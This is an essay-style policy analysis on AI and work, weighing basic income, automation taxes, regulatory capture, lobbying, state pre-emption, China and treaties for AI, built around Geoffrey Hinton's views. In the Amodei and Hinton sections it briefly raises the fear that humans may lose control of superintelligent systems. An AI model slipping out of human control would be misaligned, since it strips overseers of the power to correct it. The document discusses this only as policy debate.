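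Some market economists blame the state for young people's difficulties. Ginn, in *Does the AI Revolution Help or Hurt People?*, points to licensing rules and minimum wages, which make it expensive to hire inexperienced workers and may make AI more attractive to employers. But these rules also apply to many jobs that AI can't do, and in the payroll records young people's employment grew in less exposed jobs, so the rules alone do not explain the difference between those jobs and more exposed ones.

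The mass unemployment Hinton predicted has not arrived so far, though people starting out in jobs exposed to AI are probably finding it harder to get hired. This only partly tests his claim, which depends on AI that can do all routine intellectual work. His forecast about profits is also hard to test, because labour's share of American business income fell to a record low in 2025 but had been falling since about 2000.

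### Basic income and dignity

If the gains from AI go to a few people, the most direct remedy is to give everyone else money. Hinton said in 2024 that he had advised the British government that a universal basic income was a good idea. This is a regular payment to everyone, with no means test or work requirement. He told Bartlett in 2025 that it was "a good start" and would stop people starving. But he added that many people's dignity depends on their job, and that paying them the same money to sit around would damage it.

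Giving $12,000 a year to each of roughly 265 million American adults would cost about $3.2 trillion, or a tenth of national income, before the government taxed any of it back. Most federal revenue comes from taxes on wages, so the money would be hardest to raise if AI eliminated many jobs, as Hinton fears.

Critics usually object that free money discourages work. In the largest American trial, which Sam Altman helped to fund, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years, while 2,000 others received $50. Eva Vivalt and her colleagues reported in 2024 that the first group worked about 1.3 hours less a week than the second, and that its labour force participation was 2 percentage points lower. In a smaller German trial, 122 people received €1,200 a month for three years. They worked as much as the comparison group and were more satisfied with their lives. The effect on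 work therefore seems small, and it would hardly matter in an economy that no longer needed much human labour.

These trials provide little evidence about dignity, because the participants could still get jobs and knew the money would stop. In a more direct test at a Rohingya refugee camp in Bangladesh, Reshmaan Hussam and her colleagues (2022) randomly offered some refugees paid survey work and gave others the same money without requiring work. In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, they report that the work improved mental health far more than the money did, and that two-thirds of those employed would have kept working without pay.

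That supports Hinton, though people in a camp have little else to do. Bruenig (2026) argues in *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state* that rich countries already know how to support people without jobs, and that higher productivity makes this easier to pay for. At any given time most Americans do not have a job, counting children, pensioners and full-time carers, and few people think pensioners lack dignity. The damage Hinton fears may come partly from being out of work when others expect you to have a job, and that could change if most people were also out of work.

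Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents, would rather keep people in work. According to Irwin and Brown, he wants the government to spend the revenue from AI's productivity gains on jobs in care, education and public services. This meets Hinton's objection better than a basic income does, if people want these services and don't prefer to get them from a machine.

### Taxing automation

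Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, argue that a basic income would not remove firms' incentive to replace workers. In their model, workers spend part of their wages on their own industry's products. A firm that replaces a worker keeps the whole saving but shares the lost sales with its competitors.

In their illustrative figures, a worker costs $100, an AI system costs $30, and each displaced worker costs the industry $35 in sales. A firm that replaces a worker in an industry of ten firms saves $70 and bears only $3.50 of the lost sales. Suppose that the cost of fitting AI into the firm rises steadily from nothing for the easiest task to $100 for the hardest. Each firm will then automate 66.5 per cent of its tasks. All ten would earn more if they stopped at 35 per cent, so in this example shareholders lose as well as workers.

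A basic income doesn't change the firm's choice, because the firm gets the extra sales whether it automates or not. A tax on profit doesn't change it either, because the most profitable choice before the tax is still the most profitable after it. A tax of $31.50 on each automated task, which applies Hinton's mechanism to jobs, would reduce every firm's automation to 35 per cent.

In the model, paying people because they have lost a job helps in a way that paying everyone does not. The model assumes that displaced workers recover 30 per cent of their lost income through new jobs or benefits. If insurance such as the scheme Litan (2026) proposes in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* raised that to 80 per cent, the gap between what firms do and what would be best for all of them would shrink from 31.5 percentage points to 9.

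The size of the problem is also uncertain. The basic model covers one industry and assumes that owners spend none of their profits there. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax this assumption and still find that firms automate too much. But a central bank could make up for some of the lost spending by cutting interest rates.

A tax on automated tasks would be hard to collect. If four colleagues of Hinton's niece retire and the health service doesn't replace them, an inspector would have to decide whether AI took their jobs. A tax on all use of AI would be simpler, but it would also fall on a doctor who uses AI to treat more patients. Santens (2026), in *A 4-Day Workweek, Medicare for All, and the Tax That Gets Us*, suggests letting companies avoid the tax by sharing the gains through a four-day week at full pay, lower prices or payments to displaced workers. This is close to Hinton's wish for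 rules under which a company profits by doing good, but officials would have to check whether each company had shared enough.

Economists have traditionally opposed taxes on machines. In 1971 Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed that, under certain conditions, a government should tax people's incomes and let firms produce as efficiently as possible. More recent work allows exceptions when the government can't easily compensate the losers. *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, by Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles (2022), finds a case for taxing robots while workers who are too old to change occupation are still employed, but not after they retire. *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, by Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning (2023), puts the best tax on robots between 1 and 3.7 per cent, far below the tax in the layoff model.

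A more modest reform, taxing labour at a similar rate to equipment and software, should appeal to market economists too. Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo found in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020) that the United States taxed labour at more than 25 per cent and equipment and software at about 5 per cent. Suppose a clerk would work for $75 a day but costs the employer $100 after tax, while an AI system costs $85 before tax and $90 after. The employer will choose the AI although the clerk is cheaper before tax. Similar rates would remove this push towards automation without requiring anyone to identify which tasks had been automated.

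### Taxing the gains

A government that wants to share the gains without slowing automation can tax profits. In the layoff model, such a tax raises money without changing how much firms automate, so it could help pay for a basic income but wouldn't save jobs.

However, the tax has to reach the companies that gain from AI, and Hinton says these will include both the company that supplies it and the company that uses it. Fore cites an HSBC estimate from November 2025 that OpenAI would make no profit until at least 2030. A special tax on AI developers might therefore raise little for years, while an insurer or a bank that had halved its staff paid nothing extra. A general tax on high profits would cover both kinds of company, as long as they could not move those profits to another country.

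### Steering AI towards workers

A government could try to steer companies towards developing certain kinds of AI, instead of compensating people afterwards. Anton Korinek and the Nobel laureate Joseph Stiglitz examine this idea in *Steering Technological Progress*. If redistribution cost nothing, they argue, society should always choose the most productive technology and compensate the losers. Because redistribution does have a cost, a less productive technology that does less harm to workers may be preferable.

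Suppose technology A produces 120, of which workers get 40 and owners 80, while technology B produces 110, of which workers get 70 and owners 40. Under A, the government could bring workers up to 70 by taxing owners. If a fifth of the tax were lost in the transfer, owners would pay 37.5 and keep 42.5, so they would be better off than under B, and workers would be equally well off. If two-fifths were lost, owners would pay 50 and keep only 30, and everyone could do better under B. The case for steering technology is therefore stronger in countries that redistribute less efficiently, and a country with Denmark's welfare system would need it less than the United States.

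A government could steer AI development by paying for research into AI that helps nurses or electricians do more, buying such tools for its own hospitals, or ending tax advantages for replacing staff. Acemoglu told Lichtenberg that the most valuable AI would let workers do things they couldn't do before. The payroll records give this some support, since employment has held up where people use AI to assist their work.

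But officials would often find it hard to tell AI that helps workers from AI that replaces them, because the effect depends partly on demand for the work. A chatbot for complaint letters makes Hinton's niece five times as productive, but it also makes four of her colleagues unnecessary unless people want more letters. A government could more safely support tools in fields where demand is plainly unmet, such as health care for people who can't get an appointment.

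Korinek and Stiglitz also find that steering technology to suit human labour at first becomes more valuable as machines improve, because more workers need protecting. Past a certain point, human labour is worth so little that steering wastes more than it saves, and governments do better to redistribute. Hinton expects AI to pass that point. When Bartlett asked what work would remain for people, Hinton answered that perhaps some kinds of creativity would remain for a while, but that superintelligence means "nothing remains".

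## Who would write the rules, and for whom

Everything Hinton recommends, from rules on feeds to compulsory safety research, depends on a government that can write good rules and will enforce them. He has doubts about both, since companies may control the politicians and the politicians may not understand AI. In The Singju Post's transcript, Bartlett raised the politicians' lack of understanding, recalling senators who asked Mark Zuckerberg the wrong questions, and Hinton supported the point with the "A1" story.

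Politicians' ignorance of technology is easier to fix than their dependence on companies. A legislature can hire engineers, and Congress had its own technology advisers, the Office of Technology Assessment, until it stopped funding them in 1995. But a politician who relies on an industry's money may not want better advice. A more awkward possibility for Hinton, raised by the economist George Stigler, is that an industry may get the rules it wants even from politicians who are neither ignorant nor corrupt.

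### Stigler's theory of regulation

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator or its rules come to serve the firms the regulator should control. Sometimes it involves plain corruption. Third Bit's *Regulatory Capture* (2026) gives the example of the US agency that oversaw offshore drilling before the Deepwater Horizon platform exploded in 2010, killing eleven workers. Federal investigators found that the agency had accepted meals, gifts and some illegal payments from the companies it regulated.

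In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), Stigler described something more ordinary. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. The state has a power that no company has. It can take people's money and forbid them to trade.
2. An industry can profit from that power through subsidies, limits on new competitors, restrictions on rival products, or legally fixed prices. Established firms often prefer limits on competitors to a subsidy, because newcomers would arrive to share the subsidy.
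3. Politicians need votes and money, and an organised industry can supply some of both.
4. The people who pay for the favour are numerous and each loses little, so few of them find it worth their while to learn about it or resist.

Suppose a rule keeps new AI companies out of a market and lets three established ones charge more. A hundred million customers lose $10 a year each, or $1 billion in all. The three companies gain $300 million each, or $900 million, so society loses $100 million. Each company would be willing to spend $50 million lobbying for the rule. A customer who spent an evening studying it would probably use time worth more than the $10 they stand to lose.

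Stigler's best-known example was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new airline onto the main American routes since Congress created it in 1938. He also compared the weight limits that states set for lorries in the early 1930s. Limits tended to be higher where farmers owned many lorries, and where railways carried goods over long distances and so faced less competition from lorries. States with better roads also tended to have higher limits, so the public interest in protecting roads explained part of the pattern.

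The theory does not easily explain later events or some earlier ones. Congress opened the airline business to competition in 1978, although most airlines objected, and then closed the board. The 1962 drug law and the 1966 car safety law also imposed costs on a few large companies for the benefit of a scattered public, which Stigler's fourth step makes unlikely. The political scientist James Q. Wilson argued in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980) that a scandal or a skilled campaigner can hold the public's attention long enough for a law to pass, as thalidomide did for the 1962 drug law.

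A company's support for a rule also doesn't prove capture, because a rule can benefit both the company and the public. The critic has to show that the public would have done better under another rule that was actually available. People who accuse AI companies of capture often show only that the companies would benefit.

In an article described in Legal Theory Blog's *Bietti & Bellon on Technological Capture* (2026), Elettra Bietti and Anne Bellon argue that classic theories of regulatory capture themselves encouraged a style of technology regulation that let the biggest companies grow. They think officials now depend on those companies for information and digital infrastructure, which gives the companies influence without any bargain over votes or money. Their argument fits AI well, because a regulator that needs a developer's chips, staff and test results to judge its model is in a weak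 position to disagree with the developer.

### Cochrane's case against regulating AI

The economist John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution made a broader argument in *AI, Society, and Democracy: Just Relax* (2024), an essay responding to general calls for AI regulation. He wrote it before Hinton put his case to Bartlett.

Cochrane first argues that nobody foresaw the social and political effects of the printing press, the steam engine or the internet, and that historians still disagree about some of them. A regulator who wants to prevent AI's effects on society would have to predict them, and Cochrane sees no reason to think that today's officials can.

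He then doubts that officials would use the power well. He thinks companies would capture the regulator and use it against competitors, and that rules about what AI may tell people would easily turn into censorship. He would rather rely on competition, free speech and the rule of law. For workers who lose their jobs, he favours a general safety net that cushions any misfortune, whether or not AI caused it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law article, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. It says judges should adapt existing law case by case, because early legislation rests on unreliable forecasts and invites capture.

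Cochrane's point about forecasting is a good reply to Hinton's example of the feed. Most of the better experiments did not find the shift towards extremes that many people had expected. A law written in 2018 to prevent that shift might have failed to address whatever harm feeds actually do.

But people have sometimes predicted harm correctly. In 1925, when American companies had just begun adding lead to petrol, the physician Alice Hamilton and other public health experts warned that it would poison people. The government let the companies continue, and the United States did not finish removing lead from petrol for road vehicles until 1996. Medical forecasts like this one are easier than the political forecasts Cochrane mainly has in mind, but some of Hinton's warnings, such as those about engineered viruses and attacks on power systems, are closer to the medical kind.

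Waiting, like the experiments Gans proposed, is safe only if society can correct the mistake afterwards. Cochrane gives little weight to the possibility that mistakes with AI might be harder to correct than those with earlier technologies, so his argument applies much better to chatbots and feeds than to superintelligence.

Officials can still intervene in the AI business without a law. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that the Trump administration improvised regulation twice in one summer because of fears about cyberattacks, first over Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and then over OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Someone who values the rule of law as much as Cochrane does should prefer a published rule, even a fairly strict one, to such improvisation.

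### Whether safety rules shut out small companies

Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in technology start-ups, makes the most dramatic version of the accusation. In a clip on Chicago Booth's *Capitalisn't*, he says Biden administration officials told investors not to fund AI start-ups because the government was going to control the technology completely. This is one side's account of a private conversation, and Congress passed no law giving the government such control. But the account explains why some investors see any proposal to license AI as a plan for a cartel.

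Better evidence comes from Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, which took effect in 2018. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen and her colleagues found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared and that the arrival of new ones fell by half. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found in *Privacy and Market Concentration* that websites used 15 per cent fewer outside technology suppliers soon after the law began, and mostly dropped the smaller ones. Concentration among those suppliers rose by 17 per cent, though by the end of the year websites were using as many of them as before. Some of the lost apps may have made money by misusing people's data, which the law was meant to stop.

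The GDPR covers almost every business that handles personal data, but the state laws on frontier AI put their main duties on a few large developers, so they require little of a start-up with ten employees.

Pre-release approval would be a bigger obstacle. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a column by the conservative commentator Erick Erickson, argues that if approval depended on a model's size, Anthropic would clear the threshold and start-ups would not. This is slightly muddled, because a start-up with a model below the threshold would not need approval. The rule would hurt a start-up once it had grown enough to challenge the leaders, which is when competition matters most to customers.

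A government could reduce that burden without dropping the review. The FDA waives its application fee for a small company's first new drug. An AI regulator could do the same for small AI companies and lend them expert testers. If the established companies supported the approval requirement but fought such help for newcomers, that would be fairly good evidence of regulatory capture.

### Amodei's proposal to slow down

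The dispute became much less theoretical on 12 September 2026. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which asked the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, as ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026) reports. Wood (2026), in *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence*, describes its three steps:

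- Outside evaluators would work inside each company, with about the same access as its own risk staff. Amodei committed Anthropic to this.
- Leading companies in democratic countries would agree on safety benchmarks and on limits to how fast their models improve. Governments would have to help, partly by waiving antitrust law, which forbids competitors to agree on how much they will produce.
- Democracies would then seek to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

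Hinton told ABC Radio in Australia that the warning was sensible. He said nobody knows whether people can keep control of systems smarter than themselves, and it would be foolish to build such systems before finding out. He may still think, as he did in 2025, that competition will prevent a slowdown, even though he praises the idea.

On 16 September, four days after the essay, Hinton spoke at Sanders's private briefing for senators of both parties. He afterwards backed drug-style approval, which would bind Anthropic whether or not Amodei kept his promises. The briefing was also a modest remedy for the ignorance that Bartlett complained about, because it gave senators advice from an unpaid scientist and not only from the companies. However, one scientist with strong opinions cannot replace a permanent expert staff.

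Amodei's critics suspected a cartel. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, accused the companies of seeking regulatory capture and wrote that METR, the evaluation group Amodei had named, was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". Erickson's column in The Patriot Post quotes these remarks and adds that Amodei's essay called for audits, a fixed cost that large companies absorb easily, but did not mention liability, which grows with the harm a product does. Erickson discloses that Anthropic's model, Claude, wrote nearly all of the column at his request. This is a reason to be careful with the column's claims about who paid for what, though it doesn't affect the strength of the argument.

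Anthropic has not always avoided liability, which weakens the column's point about it. In July 2024 the company asked California to remove pre-harm enforcement from SB 1047 and rely more on making developers pay after harm occurred. It was asking for weaker regulation and a larger role for liability, roughly the opposite of what the column would lead readers to expect.

Reason's *AI executives want international regulation. They could just slow down themselves* (2026) raises the question of why AI companies don't slow down on their own. The answer is the prisoner's dilemma that Jones described. Suppose two AI companies each earn $2 billion a year if both race, and $4 billion if both slow down, because they then spend less on chips and compete less fiercely. If only one slows down, it earns nothing and its rival earns $6 billion. Neither will slow down alone, but both would welcome an agreement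 that the government enforced.

Those figures fit a safety agreement and a cartel equally well, since in both cases the companies earn more and customers wait longer for better models. The difference is whether the public gets enough safety in return, which depends on who sets the limits, who chooses and pays the evaluators, and whether a newcomer may still enter the market. Sacks has a point about the evaluators, even if he is wrong about METR, because a company that picks its own inspectors can pick friendly ones.

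### The argument over motives

Scott Alexander (2026), a blogger who has written about AI risk for years, calls the cynical explanations clearly false in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. He says experts with no stake in the companies are just as worried, and cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, in which more than half put the chance of human extinction or similar disempowerment at 10 per cent or higher. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are both worried, and neither is tied to a big AI company. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, is not worried and runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

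Alexander also shows that Amodei held these views long before he had anything to sell. In 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, Amodei took part in a long debate about the dangers of superintelligence. In 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he said publicly that he hoped AI organisations would cooperate. An adviser he hired proposed a coalition of laboratories that would eventually work with an international body like NATO. The adviser said that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win.

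This is persuasive evidence that Amodei means what he says, but Stigler's theory could still hold because it doesn't require anyone to lie. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle illustrated the usual pattern with laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported them for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported them because they sold more when the shops were shut. The Baptists' sincerity didn't stop the bootleggers from profiting. Hinton could likewise support regulation for moral reasons without knowing which of his allies support it for profit, and a founder who thinks his own company is the safest may have both motives.

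Tyler Cowen (2026), in *The correct model of AI CEO behavior*, agrees with Alex Tabarrok, the critic of the FDA, that the standard model of regulatory capture does not fit AI CEOs' behavior. Both are market-oriented economists who might have been expected to suspect it. Cowen thinks Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk each sincerely believe the world will be better off if their own company wins, and that they care more about winning than about controlling a regulator. This resembles Hinton's view that Altman wants power as well as money.

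Cowen tests for a cartel by looking at spending on compute, which kept growing while the executives talked about a pause. Companies that had agreed to produce less would be buying fewer chips. The growth in spending also suggests that nobody had slowed down in September, which is a reason not to treat Amodei's essay as a substitute for rules.

Other critics accept the need for regulation but object to who would write it. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is foolish to deny that AI needs rules but would not let Anthropic and OpenAI write them. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, argues that the companies do not need to capture rules they created.

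The federal government made a voluntary accord with AI companies. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (Brookings Institution, 2026), Tom Wheeler objects that the accord lets the companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. He had already argued in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* that laboratories' decisions need to serve the public interest. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) also calls for binding enforcement or federal oversight to back the voluntary promises.

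Wheeler's career is a small piece of evidence that an official can resist capture by the companies he regulates. He led the lobbying groups of the American cable and mobile phone industries before President Obama made him head of the agency that regulates both. Stigler's readers would have expected him to favor the industry, but in 2015 his agency adopted strict rules on how internet providers treat traffic, and the industry sued to stop them. His successor repealed the rules two years later, so a rule that depends on one official may not last.

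### Lobbying and elections

Meta reported spending about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic about $3 million each. Election spending is larger. Leading the Future, a political fund whose main backers include Andreessen's firm and Greg Brockman, raised $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who want light, uniform national rules. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta prepared to spend $65 million on state elections. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

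These sums are large for the purpose, since the average winner of a seat in the House of Representatives spent under $3 million in 2022. But they do not show that companies control politicians. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003), by Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder, reviewed about 40 studies and found that in three out of four, donations had no significant effect on how legislators voted or had the opposite effect to the one expected. Voting data would not, however, show the influence of a lobbyist who persuades a committee to change one definition or not to hold a vote.

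In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues set out to map the industry's interference in regulation and governments' complicity in it. AI money given to Public First Action complicates that picture because it funds the case for regulation. A skeptic could answer that both sides now depend on AI money.

### The attempt to override state laws

The states have been much more active than Congress. According to the National Conference of State Legislatures, where Hinton spoke in July 2026, 38 states adopted about 100 AI measures in 2025. Most deal with narrower matters, such as deepfakes or the government's use of AI, rather than frontier models.

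Many technology companies would rather have federal pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the measure that July by 99 votes to 1. Supporters tried again with the annual defence bill and failed.

President Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025. He told the Justice Department to set up a team to sue states over their AI laws. He also told the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered too burdensome and to withhold some broadband money from the states that had passed them. An executive order can direct federal officials, but only Congress or a court can cancel a state law.

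In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a uniform national standard, according to a Hoover Institution paper on AI regulation. In June Trump created a voluntary scheme under which developers share models with federal evaluators, and specified that his order does not authorise compulsory licensing. He had withdrawn a more ambitious draft because he did not want to hinder American leadership in AI. The accord that Wheeler criticises was also voluntary. In the United States, binding rules on frontier developers still come mainly from state laws such as California's SB 53, which remains in force.

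A reasonable argument for pre-emption is that differing state rules could be too expensive for small companies. If 50 states each required a different annual report costing $200,000, a developer would pay $10 million a year, which OpenAI could easily afford but a small company might not survive. A single national law with real duties would solve that problem and fit Hinton's argument, but pre-emption with little in its place would remove the rules.

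OpenAI's own proposal for a federal framework shows how easily the first can become the second. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed it in June and found that the company had specified pre-emption in far more detail than the measurement methods, the thresholds or the bodies that would assess its models. Anthropic published a rival framework eight days later, with a testing regime modelled on aviation safety.

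### Resisting rules and shaping them

Companies have so far both resisted rules that would cost them money, as we would expect if Hinton is right about profit, and tried to shape rules to their advantage, as we would expect if Stigler is right.

| Episode | What companies did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, 2024 | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it; Anthropic asked for changes and got several, then gave it mild support | The legislature passed it and the governor vetoed it |
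| Ten-year limit on state laws, 2025 | Large technology firms and investors lobbied for it; Amodei opposed it in public | The Senate rejected it by 99 to 1 |
| SB 53, 2025 | Trade groups objected; Anthropic endorsed it | It became law, with much smaller penalties than SB 1047 |
| Federal frameworks, 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic each published one | The government made a voluntary accord |

The leading developers resisted rules first and most strongly where they threatened real penalties. As some regulation began to look unavoidable, the developers moved from opposing it to drafting it, which is consistent with Stigler's view that industries try to shape their own regulation. Axios reported in July 2026 that Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, all wanted outsiders to test frontier models before release. That month more than 1,100 employees of frontier laboratories,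 including Amodei, asked the US government to support an international effort to pace AI, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026).

He might have been surprised by how little the industry agreed. His example depends on firms having a common interest, as the airlines did. Anthropic and Andreessen's firm are funding opposite sides in the same elections, and a developer that publishes its weights has different interests from one that sells access. Those divisions give legislators some freedom, and the 99 to 1 vote is hard to explain if companies control the Senate.

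The companies have mostly delayed and weakened regulation. SB 53 may simply be a better law than SB 1047, as people who worry about small developers believe. But its fines are too small to change what is profitable, so by Hinton's test the states have so far passed rules about information, with very few that affect profit.

### Losing ground to China

The objection politicians hear most often is that regulation would let China take the lead. Hinton told Bartlett that he had recently seen an American advertisement making this argument. He grants that rules would put a country at some competitive disadvantage, but he thinks winning is not worth harming one's own society. He also objected to Bartlett's word "kneecap" because it implies that regulation is very harmful.

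Hinton's answer works best when the harm falls within the country that regulates. If Americans make YouTube's feed calmer, they benefit without giving China an advantage in weapons or medicine. The answer works less well for the most capable models. A government that believed AI would decide the next war might accept considerable harm to its own society to avoid coming second, and that would not be irrational. An American rule would also reduce only the American share of the danger Hinton fears most.

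Rules differ in how much they would affect the American lead over China in AI. Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* summarises Scott Alexander's argument that safety regulation would add at most 1 to 2 per cent to the cost of training a model, while the United States has about ten times as much compute as China. A 2 per cent increase in cost would shrink that tenfold advantage to about 9.8 times. Alexander thinks export controls on chips matter far more, since he estimates they could move the advantage anywhere between 1.7 and 30 times. He adds that some people who oppose safety rules because of China also support selling it chips.

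That estimate covers testing and paperwork. A long review before release would take time rather than money, and the American lead is much smaller in time than in compute. One estimate puts the best open models about four months behind. If Chinese developers are that close, a six-month review would let them offer a comparable product first. The American developer could keep improving its models during the review, so it would lose customers before its technical lead shrank. A slowdown like Amodei's would also reduce the technical lead, which is why his third step matters.

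Chinese competitors are regulated too. Since March 2022 China has required companies to let users switch off personalised recommendations and has forbidden algorithms that encourage addiction. These rules are closer to what Hinton wants for YouTube than anything in American federal law. Since August 2023 companies have also had to register many public chatbots with the authorities after a security assessment. They had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025, which suggests that rapid growth is possible under an approval system.

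The Chinese rules also reflect badly on Hinton's case because they require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and the authorities use them to control what people can read, which is the kind of censorship Cochrane fears. The rules deal mainly with what AI tells the public, so they are weak evidence that Beijing would accept limits on its most powerful models. Officials softened the 2023 rules before adopting them and exempted research that companies do not offer to the public, presumably because they too worried about falling behind.

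### Agreements between countries

If a rule in one country moves danger abroad, the remedy is a rule that several countries share. The laboratory employees asked for one in July 2026, and Amodei's second and third steps lead towards one. In October, Hinton and 400 other scientists called for a global body to contain AI. The proposals differ mainly in who joins first. Amodei would start with companies in democracies, which is quicker. But an agreement without China would not answer the American objection.

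The treaty on the ozone layer is the most encouraging precedent. In 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to cut production of CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, and to restrict trade in them with countries that stayed out. DuPont, the largest manufacturer, had resisted controls for years but came to support an international agreement, partly because it expected to sell the substitutes. DuPont profited from the rule and the public gained protection from ultraviolet radiation, so Stigler and Hinton could both cite the treaty in support of their views.

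AI lacks two of the things that made the Montreal Protocol work. Scientists could measure the ozone layer from the ground and from space, but nobody can measure how close a laboratory is to losing control of a model. DuPont also had a safer product to sell. No company can yet offer a superintelligent system that it knows how to control, so firms that gave up the dangerous version would have nothing to replace it with.

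### Pressure from the public

When Bartlett asked what ordinary people should do, Hinton said they could do little except press their governments to force the big companies to work on safety. He compared this to climate change, where he thinks the outcome will depend on whether governments can control the energy companies' lobbyists, and hardly at all on whether people sort their rubbish.

Stigler's theory explains why that is difficult. One voter's letter changes nothing, and voters have better things to do than write one. But the theory assumes that people do not notice what a rule costs them, and AI is no longer an obscure subject. *Half the public wants to pause AI* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that by September 2026 half of American adults wanted to pause the development of advanced AI. Ibrahim, writing in a libertarian magazine, asks why regulators should be expected to measure catastrophic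 risks better than companies that struggle to do it themselves. Public opinion can't settle that question, but it can give a legislature a reason to pay for people who might.

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that business usually wins when voters are not watching and often loses when they are. That suggests a limit to Hinton's remedy. Public anger can get a law passed, but officials settle its thresholds, definitions and deadlines over the following years, in meetings attended mostly by companies. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree who needs a whole day to say hello. The public may lose interest before these institutions finish writing the rules.

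The history of car safety suggests one way around this. In 1981 the Reagan administration cancelled a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts, and the public barely reacted. Insurance companies sued because they paid for the injuries, and in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that the government had not justified the change. Compulsory insurance for AI developers could create a similar group of companies, with money, lawyers and a financial incentive to keep pressing for safety after public attention had faded.
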